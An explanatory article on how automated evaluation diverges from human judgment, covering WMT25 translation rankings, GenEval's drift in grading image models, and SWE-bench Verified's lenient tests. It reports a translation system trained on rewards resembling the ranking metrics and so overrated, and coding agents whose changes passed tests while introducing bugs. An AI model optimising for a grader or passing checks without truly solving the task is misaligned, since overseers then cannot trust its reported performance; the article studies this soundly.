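WMT's main translation task in 2025 compared 60 systems, 36 from participants and 24 that the organisers added, mostly language models. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) explains that human evaluation of every system would have cost too much, so the organisers first ranked the systems with a combined proxy score called AutoRank. They then chose about 18 systems for human evaluation in each of 16 language pairs, starting with the eight highest-ranked small, open systems and filling the remaining places with the next best of any kind. AutoRank remained the official result for the systems that were not chosen, so human raters could not correct an unfairly low score.

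For most languages AutoRank combined five scores. Two came from GEMBA, with GPT-4.1 and Command A as the automated judges. The other three came from XCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi. The organisers hoped that different kinds of metric would make different mistakes. Because the metrics use different scales, a program first converted each system's score:

z = (score − median score) / (best score − 25th percentile)

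The program averaged the five z values with equal weights. It then rescaled the averages so that the best system received a score of 1 and the worst received a score equal to the number of systems.

Shy-hunyuan-MT (Shy), a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent, won in nearly every language pair. Its scores for English to Egyptian Arabic show how it won. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the raw scores below, and the z values follow from the formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general-purpose language model from Google.

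| Metric | Shy, raw | Gemini, raw | Shy, z | Gemini, z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.388 | 0.267 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.552 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| MetricX | −5.7 | −7.6 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| GEMBA with Command A | 76.3 | 79.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| GEMBA with GPT-4.1 | 75.0 | 84.5 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Average | | | 0.62 | 0.32 |

Both automated judges scored Gemini above Shy. The three trained metrics favoured Shy by wider margins and made up three fifths of the average, so Shy came first. Averaging five metrics protects against bias less than it seems to if several of them share the same bias, and the preliminary report warned that trained metrics often agree closely. It also warned that some developers had optimised their systems for the metrics in AutoRank, and that human ratings would replace the automatic ranking.

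### What the human raters found

For 14 of the 16 language pairs, the organisers used Error Span Annotation. An annotator reads a document in segments, usually a paragraph each, and marks every error in the translation as minor or major. The annotator then scores the segment from 0 to 100, with 0 described in the instructions as "broken", 33 as "flawed", 66 as "good" and 100 as "perfect". Marking the errors first should make the score depend less on a general impression. For the other two pairs, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, professional translators also sorted the errors into categories, and the score came from a formula that generally deducted one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

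Professional translators rated some language pairs, linguists and students rated others, and a paid crowd of bilingual speakers rated six. To save effort, the annotators rated only the half of the test material where the systems' translations differed most.

The organisers sorted the systems by average score and used a significance test to give each one a range of possible ranks. They then grouped the systems into clusters whose ranges didn't overlap. Gemini was in the top cluster of machine systems for 14 of the 16 language pairs, though the human reference was ahead of it in four of those. Shy had come first in AutoRank for every pair except English to Bhojpuri, but with human raters it reached the top cluster in only three pairs (Czech to Ukrainian, English to Italian and English to Korean).

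Three language pairs show how much the result varied. The last column gives AutoRank's pairwise accuracy over all the machine systems that people rated for that pair, excluding ties.

| From English to | Shy's AutoRank | Shy's human score | Shy's human rank among 19 entries | AutoRank's pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 3.2 out of 100 | 11–16 | 40% |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 79.9 out of 100 | 8–12 | 74% |
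| Korean | 1.0 | −2.5 (0 is perfect) | 1–3, top cluster | 87% |

AutoRank worked well for Korean, where Shy shared its cluster with only the human reference and Gemini. For Egyptian Arabic it did worse than chance, and the four systems it ranked highest all scored below 4 out of 100. A single figure for AutoRank's agreement with human ratings would hide this difference.

Shy was still the best of the small, open systems in ten language pairs and took second place overall for Russian and Czech. The Decoder's *Tencent open sources two high-performing translation models* reported that Tencent's models took the top spot in 30 of 31 language pairs at WMT. That was the automated result, and the article did not mention human evaluation.

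### Training on the metrics

Shy's developers had trained it to score well on metrics much like the ones in AutoRank. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, give the formula for the reward, the number that the training process tries to raise:

reward = 0.2 × BLEU + 0.4 × XCOMET + 0.4 × score from a DeepSeek judge

During training, the model produced several translations of the same text, and a program calculated the reward for each. The program then adjusted the model to make translations with above-average rewards more likely. A second model, trained with the same reward, learned to choose one of five candidate translations or combine them into a new one.

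According to Kocmi and colleagues, the metrics in Shy's reward were XCOMET-XXL and GEMBA with DeepSeek V3 as the judge. AutoRank used a smaller XCOMET model and ran GEMBA with other judges, so it didn't include exactly the metrics that Shy had trained on. The metrics were similar, however, and Shy also did well on MetricX, which wasn't in its reward.

When discussing the results, the organisers say only that the discrepancy "may be due to" this training. In a later section on limitations, they say more firmly that training on metrics gave such systems artificially high scores. The evaluation didn't include a version of Shy without the metric rewards, so it can't show how much of the gap those rewards caused.

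In2x and Algharb both used a technique that generates many translations and picks the one most similar to the rest, typically according to a metric. Among the systems that people rated, In2x was second to Shy in AutoRank for Japanese, but its human rank was only 9 to 16. People ranked Algharb first for English to Chinese, although AutoRank had put it behind Shy and Gemini. Selecting outputs with a metric can evidently still produce translations that people rate highly.

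Lavie and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by measuring how well each metric agreed with human ratings before and after they removed systems that might have used metrics in training. The remaining systems were mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. System-level agreement, measured by soft pairwise accuracy, rose from 0.709 to 0.770 for COMET-22, an earlier member of the COMET family. For BLEU, which few developers now optimise for, it barely changed, from 0.770 to 0.769. This is good evidence that metric training makes the metrics involved less reliable, although the removed systems may also have differed from the rest in other ways, including how often they wrote in the wrong language.

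### Output in the wrong language variety

Metric training alone is unlikely to explain a score of 3.2 out of 100. The task asked for Egyptian Arabic, which people in Egypt speak and use in informal writing. According to Kocmi and colleagues, systems tended to produce Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used across the Arab world. The organisers don't say which systems did this, but the scores suggest that many did. Nine systems scored below 4, and the rest scored 29.0 or higher. The nine included Algharb, which won for Chinese, and GemTrans, which shared first place for Italian. Both could clearly translate from English, so annotators probably scored them this low for using the wrong variety.

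A fluent, accurate translation into Modern Standard Arabic can score highly on a metric that doesn't check which variety of Arabic was required. CometKiwi received only the source text and the translation, neither of which showed the required variety. XCOMET and MetricX also received a reference in Egyptian Arabic but still ranked Shy first. GEMBA's instructions specified the target language, which may have helped. The GPT-4.1 judge and the annotators had the same top five machine systems, though in a different order. But the judge gave Shy 75 out of 100, more than 70 points above the annotators' score.

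The organisers didn't trust trained metrics for Bhojpuri and Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. For these they used only chrF++, a formula that counts shared characters and words. It ranked Shy low for Bhojpuri, with an AutoRank of 11.5, and annotators put Shy last, at 1.7 out of 100. An overlap formula can detect this kind of failure because text in the wrong language shares little with the reference. For Maasai, however, chrF++ put Shy first and annotators put it sixth. (Zheng and colleagues write that Shy achieved an AutoRank of 1.0 in all 31 directions, but their own table gives 11.5 for Bhojpuri. It also gives Shy a chrF++ score of 40.6 there, which in the organisers' preliminary table is Gemini's score. Shy's is 28.8.)

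Lavie and colleagues tested whether automated metrics and judges could identify failures, meaning translations that annotators had scored below 10. They measured this with the F1 score, which is high only if a method catches most failures and raises few false alarms, and used the best threshold for each method. For Egyptian Arabic, a second human annotator reached 98% and the best automated methods 84%. The 84% is less impressive than it looks because failures were so common that a model that saw only the source text, not the translation, reached 76%. For Serbian, where some systems used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, the second annotator reached 86% and the best automated method 74%.

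The Japanese result is better evidence about metric training than the Arabic one, because the organisers report no mix-up of languages for Japanese and Shy still fell from first place to between eighth and twelfth.

### How sound the human ratings were

The annotators often disagreed about individual translations. Everyone working on a language pair scored one common set, so the organisers could calculate the average correlation between two annotators. It was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, 0.69 for Icelandic, 0.36 for Russian, 0.28 for Japanese, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.17 for Maasai. The correlation for Arabic was probably high because complete failures were easy to tell from usable translations. Most Japanese translations were fairly good, so annotators had to agree on much finer differences.

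If 0.28 is the reliability of one Japanese rating, noise would limit even a perfect metric to a correlation of about 0.53 with ratings of single segments. The system rankings are more dependable because each Japanese system's score is an average of 378 ratings from 40 annotators. Gemini's rank range there was 2 to 4 and Shy's was 8 to 12, so random noise is unlikely to explain the gap. The English to Czech and Czech to German results are weaker evidence because each depended on a single annotator.

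As another check, the annotators rated human translations alongside the machine output, without assuming they were correct. The human translations reached the top cluster in only six of the 15 pairs that had them. For Russian, the human translation scored 70.5 and Gemini 83.4. Kocmi and colleagues point out that the translators were professionals but that their work was checked less than a published book or a sworn translation would be. Annotators may also have preferred particular wordings or styles. The organisers had also deliberately chosen hard texts for the news, speech and social media parts of the test.

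A translation researcher who looked closely at the English to Serbian ratings found problems with them. Annotators had left some non-existent words unmarked and had marked some correct passages as errors. They had also marked every word of some translations as an error just for being in the Latin alphabet, while giving those translations anything from 10 to 90 points.

The researcher rated 40 documents again, this time marking especially natural and idiomatic passages as well as errors. Gemini still scored highest, at 87.4, but the human translation was close behind at 86.9, and Shy scored 85.8. Idiomatic passages made up 4.2% of the words in the human translation, 3.6% in Gemini's and under 1% in GPT-4.1's. Annotators who mark only errors cannot directly credit such passages. This second rating also came from one person, but it makes a human translation's lower rank weaker evidence that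 a machine translated better.

Poor references also make the proxy scores less reliable. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs where the human reference was alone in the top cluster with pairs where it ranked low. For BLEU and four similar reference-based metrics, system-level agreement with human ratings was 0.14 to 0.16 lower on the pairs with weaker references. Most language-model judges avoided this problem because they work without a reference.

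### Automated metrics and judges in 2025

WMT also runs a yearly competition for metrics and judges, using the same human ratings. Its 2025 results partly contradicted the usual account that trained metrics had replaced BLEU. The figures below are averages over the 14 language pairs with references. The system-level column gives soft pairwise accuracy, and the segment-level column gives accuracy with tie calibration.

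| Metric or judge | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 as judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 (similarity of word meanings to the reference) | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF (shared character sequences) | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| A model that sees only the source text | 0.509 | 0.193 |

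Claude 4, like GPT-4.1, ranked systems well but translations of the same paragraph poorly. The trained metrics MetricX-25 and COMET-22 did worse than BLEU on both tests. Lavie and colleagues call the older metrics' success surprising and don't fully explain it. They suggest that harder source texts, longer segments and a wider range of languages may have contributed. They repeated the system-level comparison with ordinary pairwise accuracy and got almost the same ranking, so the choice of measure was not the cause. Metric-trained systems explain part of the older metrics' advantage, since COMET-22 matched BLEU when those systems were excluded.

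Small differences in BLEU are still an unreliable guide to human ratings. Lavie and colleagues estimated that two systems' BLEU scores must differ by 3.0 points for there to be an 80% chance that human ratings also show a significant difference. A gap of only 0.87 points gives an 80% chance that the difference in BLEU scores is itself statistically significant. When the gap falls between those two values, researchers can often show that one system has a higher BLEU score without having good evidence that people would notice an improvement.

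### Meta-evaluation can favour one kind of quality

The results of a meta-evaluation also depend on what the human scores mostly reflect. Shayegh and colleagues distinguish adequacy (how well a translation conveys the meaning of the source) from fluency (how grammatical and natural it sounds). They took the errors that experts had marked in five WMT datasets from 2023 and 2024, sorted them into these two groups, and calculated a score for each. In 26% to 33% of pairs of systems, one system was better on adequacy and the other on fluency.

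WMT's overall human score is roughly the sum of the adequacy and fluency penalties, so whichever varies more between systems has more influence on the ranking. On average, the variance was 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency. The overall score ranked 96% of pairs in the same order as adequacy, but only 76% in the same order as fluency. A metric that is good at detecting mistranslations therefore has an advantage over one that is good at detecting awkward prose.

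Part of this may reflect a reasonable view that errors of meaning are more serious. Another part comes from the choice of systems, which differed more in adequacy than in fluency. To reduce the effect of that choice, Shayegh and colleagues built artificial systems from the existing translations. One had the most adequate translation of each segment, another the second most adequate, and so on. They built a similar set based on fluency and tested the metrics on both sets together.

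By pairwise accuracy, CometKiwi-22-XXL fell from first to seventh of 13 metrics, while a version of MetricX that the researchers had trained themselves rose from seventh to third. The artificial systems don't resemble real ones, so the new ranking isn't necessarily the right one. But the change shows that which metric agrees best with human ratings can depend on which systems people rated. This also matters for training, because a system trained with the winning metric as its reward will inherit that metric's bias toward adequacy.

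### What changed in 2026

*WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that automated scores would no longer decide which systems people rated. All systems would get a human evaluation, under a new contrastive protocol. To limit the cost, WMT (2026) planned to rate weaker systems less and less often as results came in. Participants also received extra instructions with each text, and annotators were to count a failure to follow them as an error.

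*Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes the new protocol, a version of Error Span Annotation in which an annotator evaluates several translations of the same text at once. This should help with the disagreement seen in 2025. If a strict and a lenient annotator rate different systems' translations, the difference in strictness can look like a difference in quality, whereas a single annotator's strictness affects all the translations in much the same way.

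*In the Blind* (2026), a paper on building reference translations automatically, reports that the evaluation's released data cover 23 language campaigns, 48 systems, 102,060 annotation items and 561,481 marked errors, 49.1% of them marked as major. Only 19.2% of segment-system pairs had more than one round of annotation, whereas in 2025 every segment under Error Span Annotation had two. The data don't record error types, so researchers can't use them directly to repeat the comparison of adequacy and fluency.

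The subtitle of the organisers' findings paper, which *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites, gives the main result for the automated metrics and judges as "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". The references had also changed, and according to WMT (2026), any used in the metrics competition would be machine translations that people had edited or that a program had selected and reviewed.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an entry in that competition, an automated judge that ranked edited machine translations best, with an average rank of 1.3. Translations that people had written from scratch had an average rank of 13.3. The edited versions may have been more polished, or the judge may favour translations that follow the structure of the source closely, as machine output tends to, and penalise the freer choices of a human translator. The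 paper leaves the question open because its analysis had no human ratings to compare with. In 2005, by contrast, BLEU ranked an edited machine translation too low.

Some developers have moved from trained metrics to automated judges. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from Cohere, says that XCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation, and uses GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge instead. Others use judges to build their systems. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, generated many candidate translations for each text, had language models compare them in pairs, and kept the one with the most wins. An automated judge with similar preferences could then overrate the result, much as AutoRank's metrics overrated Shy.

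## Image generation: GenEval's error grew as the models improved

Shy's automated scores were too high, probably in part because its developers had trained it on similar metrics. GenEval, a benchmark for models that make pictures from written prompts, had the opposite problem. By 2025 it was scoring the best models far too low, and this error did not depend on anyone gaming the benchmark.

### How GenEval grades an image

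Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, used templates to write 553 short prompts in six categories. They ask for one object, two objects, a certain number of objects, an object of a certain colour, two objects in a certain position, or two objects of different colours. A program grades each image as follows:

1. An object detector called Mask2Former searches the image. It learned to recognise objects from COCO, a collection of labelled photographs covering 80 everyday categories. For each object it finds, it gives a label, a box, an outline and a confidence between 0 and 1. The program ignores anything below 0.3, or below 0.9 if the prompt asks for a number of objects.
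2. If the prompt gives a number, the count has to match it exactly.
3. If the prompt gives a colour, the program crops the image to the object's box and paints the background grey. CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, then chooses the closest of ten colours.
4. If the prompt gives a position, the program compares the centres of the two boxes.

An image passes only if everything in the prompt is right. The overall score is the average pass rate across the six categories.

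The position rule requires a minimum distance between the centres. If y is measured downwards from the top of the image and h is the height of a box, object B counts as below object A when:

y_B > y_A + 0.1 × (h_A + h_B)

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *GenEval 2* that this rule can reject a correct image of a suitcase under a table. Suppose a table 400 pixels high and a suitcase 300 pixels high stand on the same floor. The suitcase's centre is only 50 pixels lower than the table's, but the rule requires more than 70.

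Ghosh and colleagues compared GenEval's grades with annotations from five crowdworkers for each of 1,200 images. GenEval agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time.

That was a good result for 2023, but it came from a narrow set of images. Two models of the time, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and IF-XL, had made 400 each, and the other 400 were real images from the web. The researchers had also chosen the grader's settings to fit these ratings. For example, raising the confidence threshold for counting from 0.3 to 0.9 increased Cohen's kappa from 0.37 to 0.65. In cross-validation, the settings also worked on held-out images from the same sample, but this didn't test them on images from later models. Ghosh and colleagues did warn that the detector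 was less accurate on clip art and other images unlike photographs.

### The audit of eight models

GenEval became a standard test, and the developers of Stable Diffusion 3, Qwen-Image and many other models reported scores on it. Kamath and colleagues checked it again with eight models released over about three years. Each model made one image per prompt for the 553 prompts. Six of the models also made a second set from rewritten prompts, which expand a phrase such as "a photo of two backpacks" into a detailed description. Three annotators judged whether each image matched the original prompt, and the majority vote decided. They made 23,226 annotations in total, and all three agreed on 85.1% of the images.

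These are the results without rewriting, as percentages of images judged correct:

| Model | GenEval score | Human score | GenEval minus human | GenEval rank | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | +2.3 | 8 | 8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | −3.1 | 7 | 7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | −5.4 | 4 | 5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | −7.4 | 5 | 4 |
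| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | −10.2 | 6 | 6 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | −8.9 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | −11.0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | −17.7 | 3 | 1 |

GenEval still looks good by the usual measures of agreement. Pearson's r is 0.98, Spearman's ρ is about 0.90 and Kendall's τ is about 0.79. GenEval puts 25 of the 28 pairs of models in the right order.

But two of the three wrong pairs involve Gemini, which people ranked first and GenEval ranked third. People scored Gemini only 0.7 points above Qwen-Image, a difference of about four images, so the annotators may have put those two in the wrong order by chance. They scored it 5.4 points above Bagel, a gap too large to dismiss as noise, yet GenEval scored it 3.4 points below Bagel. Anyone choosing between Gemini and Bagel on their GenEval scores would have picked the model that follows prompts less well.

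Many of the 25 correct pairs were easy because they compare a strong model with Stable Diffusion 2.1 or XL. Among the four models that Kamath and colleagues class as state of the art (Flux, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini), GenEval ordered only four of the six pairs correctly. With rewritten prompts, it ordered 8 of 15 pairs correctly, and Spearman's ρ was 0.09. The top four human scores with these prompts were also close, between 94.8 and 96.7. But GenEval also ranked Stable Diffusion 3.5 large (human score 92.8) above Gemini (96.7).

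GenEval's error of 17.7 points in absolute scores is several times larger than the gains papers usually report over the previous best model, which Kamath and colleagues put at 2 to 3 points. The errors also vary too much between models for one correction to fix them.

### Why the error grew

Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, and attribute it to a change in the images. The detector learned what objects look like from COCO, where a dining table usually appears from above, with chairs or people around it. When the prompt asked for a dining table, the detector recognised the one Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew but labelled Bagel's a bench, with a confidence of 0.86, so Bagel's image failed. Bagel also correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, but the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird. Toothbrushes in COCO tend to be in bathrooms or people's hands, while birds tend to be in the sky.

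Newer models can draw unusual scenes and viewpoints that older ones could not, and a fixed detector may be worse at recognising them. The two examples fit this explanation, but they don't show how much of the error it accounts for.

Some of the error would have appeared even if the grader had been equally accurate on every model's images. Suppose it always misjudges 17% of images, as it did in 2023, and is as likely to reject a correct image as to accept a wrong one. If H is the share of a model's images that people accept, then:

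expected GenEval score = 0.83 × H + 0.17 × (1 − H)

For Stable Diffusion 2.1, with H at 0.425, this gives 45%, almost exactly its actual score. For Gemini, with H at 0.931, it gives 78%, close to the actual 75.4%. Mistaken rejections and mistaken acceptances nearly cancel out when about half of a model's images are wrong. When almost all the images are right, few wrong ones remain to be accepted by mistake, so nearly every error lowers the score. Under these assumptions, a perfect model would score only 83%.

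The real errors may not have been so evenly balanced, but the calculation shows that the gap in total scores can grow without the grader becoming less accurate on each image. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers would have to count mistaken rejections and acceptances separately for each model.

GenEval's initial error is also uncertain. In the 2023 study, GenEval already gave lower scores than people did, at 50 against 57 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 61 against 72 for IF-XL. In the 2025 audit, people gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 only 42.5. The two studies used different images and asked different questions. The 2023 annotators reported counts, colours and positions separately and also rated the overall match, while the 2025 annotators answered yes or no about the whole prompt.

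The wording of such questions can affect the result of a meta-evaluation. In *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected over 100,000 annotations using four sets of questions and found that a metric could do better in one setting and worse in another. The audit's trend is more reliable than its starting point because all eight models went through the same procedure.

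### A nearly solved benchmark looked unsolved

With rewritten prompts, people accepted at least 94.8% of the images from each of the four state-of-the-art models. GenEval scored the same models between 79.6 and 87.2, which suggests that they failed on an eighth to a fifth of the prompts. Most of these apparent failures were GenEval's grading errors. Without rewriting, GenEval rejected about 25% of Gemini's images while people rejected about 7%, so people must have accepted at least seven in ten of the images GenEval rejected.

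Unlike the metrics that overrated Shy, GenEval underrated the best models. No developer would want this error, and a check for cheating or for training on the test would not have found it.

Researchers continued to use GenEval after the audit. *RAISE* (2026), a paper on improving images by repeatedly checking and revising them, reports a record GenEval score of 0.94 and describes the benchmark as having "strong human correlation". Once people accept about 95% of images, a higher GenEval score may mean only that the images are easier for the detector to recognise.

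### Soft-TIFA, the proposed replacement

Kamath and colleagues also built a harder benchmark, GenEval 2. It has 800 prompts, each with 3 to 10 "atoms", the separate requirements an image must meet. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven: two objects, two counts, a colour, a material and a position. Half of the 40 kinds of object come from COCO. People judged at most 35.8% of any model's images fully correct, so models have room to improve.

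The grader, Soft-TIFA, replaces the detector with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures. A template turns each atom into a question, such as "How many bicycles are in the image?", and the grader records the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. The ordinary average of these probabilities estimates the share of atoms that are correct. The geometric mean, which falls sharply when any one probability is close to zero, estimates whether the image matches the whole prompt.

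For one image of the bicycles and cows, the model gave a probability of 0.99 to five of the correct answers but almost zero to the two correct counts. The seven probabilities had an average of 0.71 and a geometric mean of 0.01.

Kamath and colleagues tested Soft-TIFA against human annotators, who judged every atom in the eight models' images for half of the prompts. Each image had only one annotator, but in a pilot with 200 images, all three annotators agreed on 91%. The paper measures how well each metric agrees with the annotators using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Soft-TIFA's geometric mean reached 94.5%. VQAScore, which uses a single question about the whole prompt, reached 92.4% with the same underlying model. TIFA, an earlier method that uses separate questions but scores each answer only as right or wrong,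 reached 91.6%.

Averaged over whole models, the atom-level scores were very good. They put all 28 pairs in the same order as people did, and were within two points of the human score for six of the eight models. The prompt-level scores had 26 pairs in the right order, including the winner, but they were too high for every model:

| Model | Human, whole prompt | Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | Difference |
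|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2.5 | 5.2 | +2.7 |
| Flux.1-dev | 15.3 | 21.1 | +5.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 26.8 | 33.8 | +7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 31.0 | 44.6 | +13.6 |

The largest error is again for Gemini, though this time its score is too high. One reason is that a geometric mean can stay fairly high despite a single mistake in a long prompt. If nine atoms have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.63, but a person would mark the prompt as failed. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores.

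Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of the question-answering model that VQAScore and Soft-TIFA rely on, released between August 2024 and September 2025. With VQAScore, each generation agreed well with people about images from models older than itself, but agreement fell as the image models got newer. This is better evidence for their explanation than the growing gap in GenEval's totals, because they measured agreement by AUROC, which doesn't depend directly on how many images are correct. Soft-TIFA showed a smaller drop, perhaps because simple questions about parts of a picture are easier to answer when the picture is unfamiliar. Kamath and colleagues say it is entirely possible that Soft-TIFA's agreement with people would fall in the same way over a longer period.

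Soft-TIFA already has one large error, on verbs, such as one animal chasing another. It gave the four state-of-the-art models an average of 31.4 on these, while people gave them 65.0.

### Checks since the audit

Some of the later checks used people and others used a second AI model. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to re-examine 227 images that GenEval had rejected. GPT-5.5 classified 190 of them (83.7%) as correct, including all 16 in the two-object category and 32 of 36 in the position category. This fits the audit, but GPT-5.5 may also make mistakes, and it examined only rejected images, so the result doesn't show how often GenEval accepted wrong ones.

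EPIC checks an image against the prompt and then edits or regenerates it. It raised one model's GenEval 2 score, measured by Soft-TIFA's geometric mean, from 34.2 to 71.5, but people did not rate those images, so the gain lacks human confirmation. Volunteers did compare EPIC's images with the unedited ones, blinded, on 200 other prompts where VQAScore had risen from 0.856 to 0.896. They preferred EPIC's images for matching the prompt 54.1% of the time, counting ties as half, and the difference was not statistically significant. Because the prompts were different, this doesn't refute the GenEval 2 result.

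*DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) did use human ratings, with one annotator per image. On 3,200 images that four recent models had made from the GenEval 2 prompts, the Spearman correlation with the human scores was 0.71 for Soft-TIFA, 0.62 for VQAScore and 0.75 for the paper's own grader. *DynEval* also tested both GenEval graders on the human ratings from 2023. The original grader's correlation was 0.48 and Soft-TIFA's was 0.60, so drift was not the original grader's only weakness, because it was less accurate even on the kind of images it was built for.

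Developers sometimes check one automated judge with another. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports GenEval 2 results from the official judge and from a second model that answered the same questions. This check can show that a result depends on one judge's quirks, but it misses mistakes that both judges make. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a newer image benchmark, the automated pass/fail decision matched people's on 348 of 365 items (95.3%). Three automated judges agreed with each other on more than 96%, so agreement between judges slightly overstated agreement with people.

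Object detectors can still grade images well if they suit the task. *NegT2IBench* (2026), which tests whether models obey prompts that exclude something, uses a detector-based grader with 1.24 billion parameters. On 600 images, each labeled by three people, the grader agreed with the human labels about as well as general-purpose judges with 8 to 38 billion parameters did.

Automated judges also agreed with people more when they compared two images than when they scored each image alone. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used automated judges to rank image-editing models and compared the results with a ranking from public votes. The correlation with the public ranking was 0.36 when the judges scored single images and 0.86 when they compared pairs. On ordinary image generation, Qwen3-VL-8B, the model inside Soft-TIFA, agreed with people's choices 49.1% of the time when it scored single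 images and 60.5% when it compared pairs. People's choices also reflect how good a picture looks, which Soft-TIFA's questions don't cover.

Counting remains hard even for recent judges. In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) themselves labelled 6,240 images of objects such as chairs, traffic lights and clover leaves. They then gave 2,280 of the images to several open models as judges, with different instructions. Compared with the human labels, every combination of judge and instructions understated the gap between two image models, Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev, by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. When the researchers added a third image model, Z-Image, the automated scores ranked it and FLUX.2-dev in the opposite order from the human labels under all four sets of instructions tested.

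Part of the difficulty was deciding whether an image was clear enough to count. The main human rater found that 88% of Qwen's traffic-light images were, but only 16% of FLUX's, and failed the rest. A judge told to return only a number cannot fail an image for being unclear, and may pass it if the number happens to match. Even on the clover images that people could count, GPT-5.5, a stronger judge, gave the same number as the human rater only 60% of the time.

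## Software engineering: passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

Running tests on code avoids some of the difficulty of grading pictures, but tests can be too lenient or too strict. Researchers have measured both errors on SWE-bench Verified, which has been a standard test of coding agents since 2024. (A coding agent is an AI model that can search a project's files, edit them and run commands.)

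### How SWE-bench Verified grades a change

The benchmark has 500 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task began with an issue, which is a report of a bug or a request for a feature. A developer submitted a fix as a pull request, or proposed change, and the project's maintainers merged it into the official code. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that two sets of tests then decide the result:

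- Some tests fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed the issue correctly.
- Regression tests pass both before and after the original fix, so a failure means that the agent has broken something else.

A change has to pass every test in both sets. The agent never sees the tests, and its score is the share of tasks it passes.

Annotators estimated that an engineer who knew the code could finish about 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified within an hour (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django.

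SWE-bench also misses some failures because it runs only the test files that the original pull request modified. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on changes from three agents, and 7.8% of the changes that had passed the benchmark failed.

Other wrong changes passed even the full tests. In one task, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly gave an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. One agent skipped the check in that mode, which removed the false error but also let SymPy accept points that did have imaginary coordinates. Wang and colleagues estimate that undetected errors raised the three agents' scores by about six percentage points.

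Maintainers also care about things that behavioural tests don't cover. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark from the company Cognition, lists six requirements for a change: it should solve the problem, break nothing else, pass the project's build and formatting checks, include tests that would have caught the bug, touch only what it needs to, and follow the project's conventions. SWE-bench Verified checks the first two.

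One FrontierCode task asks for a new function that prints every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. This doesn't affect the printed text, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each would go there. The project's maintainer counts this as a reason to reject the model's code.

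### Blinded review by maintainers

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, first compared test results with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large software projects. Developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to complete each task. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. None of those four included adequate new tests, and the reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to get each one ready to merge. The sample was tiny, and the reviewers were not blinded and did not maintain the projects.

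In March 2026 METR published a larger study that fixed most of these weaknesses. METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one maintains Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one maintains pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

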